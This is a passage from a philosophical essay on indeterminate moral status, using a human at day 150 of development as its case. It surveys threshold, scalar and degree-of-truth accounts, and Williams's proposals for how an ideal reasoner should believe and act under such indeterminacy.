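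They keep the threshold but make it less important. On their "moderate discontinuity view", crossing the threshold raises a being's status only moderately, and large differences in status come from being far above or far below it. The status of the human at day 150 could still be indeterminate, but much less would depend on it.

They illustrate a consequence of this view with an invented scale of mental capacity, on which a dolphin scores 4, a three-year-old child 6 and an adult 10, with the threshold at 5. Because the child and the dolphin are both near the threshold, the child's interests can count only moderately more than the dolphin's. If the child and the adult are equals, the adult's interests can also count only moderately more than the dolphin's. Floris and Timmer conclude that people who believe in human equality should give up the idea that persons are far superior to animals.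 Someone more confident of that superiority will take this as a reason to keep a steep threshold.

Shelly Kagan goes further and removes the threshold. He suggests that any autonomy gives a being some moral standing, and greater autonomy gives it stronger rights. But it may be unclear where autonomy begins, because autonomy depends on capacities that develop gradually, such as remembering information and choosing between preferences. Floris and Timmer point out that we have no theory of autonomy comparable to the physics of freezing.

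The objection that more capable adults would have stronger rights applies to this view too. Someone could avoid it by saying that any degree of autonomy gives a being equal status. Richard Arneson imagined a creature that sets a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and whose goal might be "lunch, now". On that view, this creature would matter as much as any human adult.

Even a theory without thresholds requires comparisons, and Schoenfield treats "better than" as vague in Amputations. Suppose the badness of killing the human at day 150 is between 40 and 60 on an invented scale, with no more exact value settled, and the good the killing would achieve is worth exactly 50. It is then indeterminate whether killing the human is worse than forgoing the good. A scalar theory removes indeterminacy about which acts are permissible by dropping the word "permissible". To remove indeterminacy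 about which act is better, it also needs exact values and exact rates of exchange between different kinds of value.

### What an ideal reasoner would conclude about day 150

Suppose a reasoner knows everything there is to know and has the best possible concepts. Her conclusion about the human at day 150 depends on which account is right.

| Account | Her conclusion |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | She knows whether the human has full status. |
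| Semantic | The human has status-140 and lacks status-160, and there is nothing further to find out. |
| Worldly, with candidate worlds | The human either has full status or lacks it, and it is indeterminate which. |
| Worldly, with missing levels | The human has moral status, but at no particular level. |
| Worldly, with degrees of truth | The human has full status to some degree, such as 0.5. |
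| Scalar, with exact values | The human has a certain amount of status, and no day is the first day of full status. |

An all-knowing reasoner believes whatever is true. So on the candidate-worlds account, if it is indeterminate whether the human has full status, it is also indeterminate whether the reasoner believes that the human does, as Williams notes. She can correctly say that the matter is indeterminate, but if someone insists on a "yes" or a "no", neither answer is determinately right or determinately wrong.

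The philosophers Cian Dorr and Michael Caie hold that people ought to have indeterminate beliefs about indeterminate matters. Williams thinks the aim of believing truths supports only the weaker claim that it is indeterminate what people ought to believe. Both views apply to human and machine reasoners alike.

### What such a reasoner should do

Someone who has to act needs advice she can follow. Williams illustrates this with a promise. You remember exactly what you said to Mary at a party, but your words were ambiguous and you were fairly drunk, so it is a borderline case whether you promised to vote for her. You have since learned that Fred has much better policies. You ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised to, but knowing this does not help you decide.

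You could treat the case as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose an act is worth 1 if the human at day 150 lacks full status and 0 if the human has it. A reasoner who is equally confident in each possibility should value the act at 0.5 and prefer an alternative certain to be worth 0.8. This method fits the epistemic account, but Williams thinks moral terms are too stable for Williamson's version of it. Williams would combine the method with basic indeterminacy in the world, as Barnes and Cameron have done for the future. They think people can be uncertain in the ordinary way about whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains, even if nothing yet settles it.

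It is odd, though, to be uncertain about something you know to be unsettled. We can wait to see what happens to the trains, but no later event will reveal the human's status on day 150. A further problem arises if the basic moral principles are themselves unsettled. Williams believes we should weigh our uncertainty about ordinary facts but disregard uncertainty about moral principles. He is inclined to treat indeterminacy in the moral code as producing the first kind of uncertainty, but admits he knows of no compelling argument for this. If it produces the second kind, the reasoner cannot use the average of 0.5.

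We have other options if we give up classical logic or its usual account of truth. "Do not kill a being with full moral status" and "Do not kill a being if it is true that it has full moral status" are normally equivalent. But if borderline statements are neither true nor false, the second rule determinately does not apply to the human at day 150. If such statements are both true and false, as some philosophers think, the second rule does apply. The wording of a moral code could therefore prevent some indeterminacy about status from becoming indeterminacy about what to do.

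Not all of the indeterminacy will disappear in this way, and a seemingly natural rule for handling what remains can give poor advice. The rule permits any act that is not truly wrong, which includes borderline acts, since nothing is true about whether they are wrong. Suppose you have promised something blue to a bower bird, which collects blue objects, and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. The rule permits either, but you should obviously bring the spoon.

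Williams prefers a theory with degrees of truth, on which you should choose the act that is permissible to the highest degree. The spoon is then a better choice than the fork, and the fork would be a better choice than a red knife. A possible weakness is that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty, to do whatever is most likely to be permissible, is known to lead to bad choices, because a small chance of doing something terrible can matter more than a large chance of doing something slightly wrong.

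The last option, which Williams calls "mind making", keeps classical logic and allows a reasoner to do anything that is not determinately wrong. If it is indeterminate whether she may end the human's life on day 150, she has to make a judgment with nothing to base it on. She must then treat similar cases the same way in future, because switching between answers could leave her with a result determinately worse than one she could have had. Birch considered a similar demand for consistency in our treatment of animals.

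Mind making resembles stipulating a boundary, but it does not settle the moral question. It remains indeterminate whether the reasoner did what she ought to have done. She does gain protection from a certain kind of criticism, since nobody can blame her for doing the wrong thing without first taking a side on the unsettled question.

Williams also explains why the agent should still feel uneasy. Once she has judged that the human has full status, she must think that killing it would be wrong and that she could just as easily have decided to kill it. Even if she made the right choice, she reached it by an unreliable method. She should choose a determinately permissible act instead if she can.
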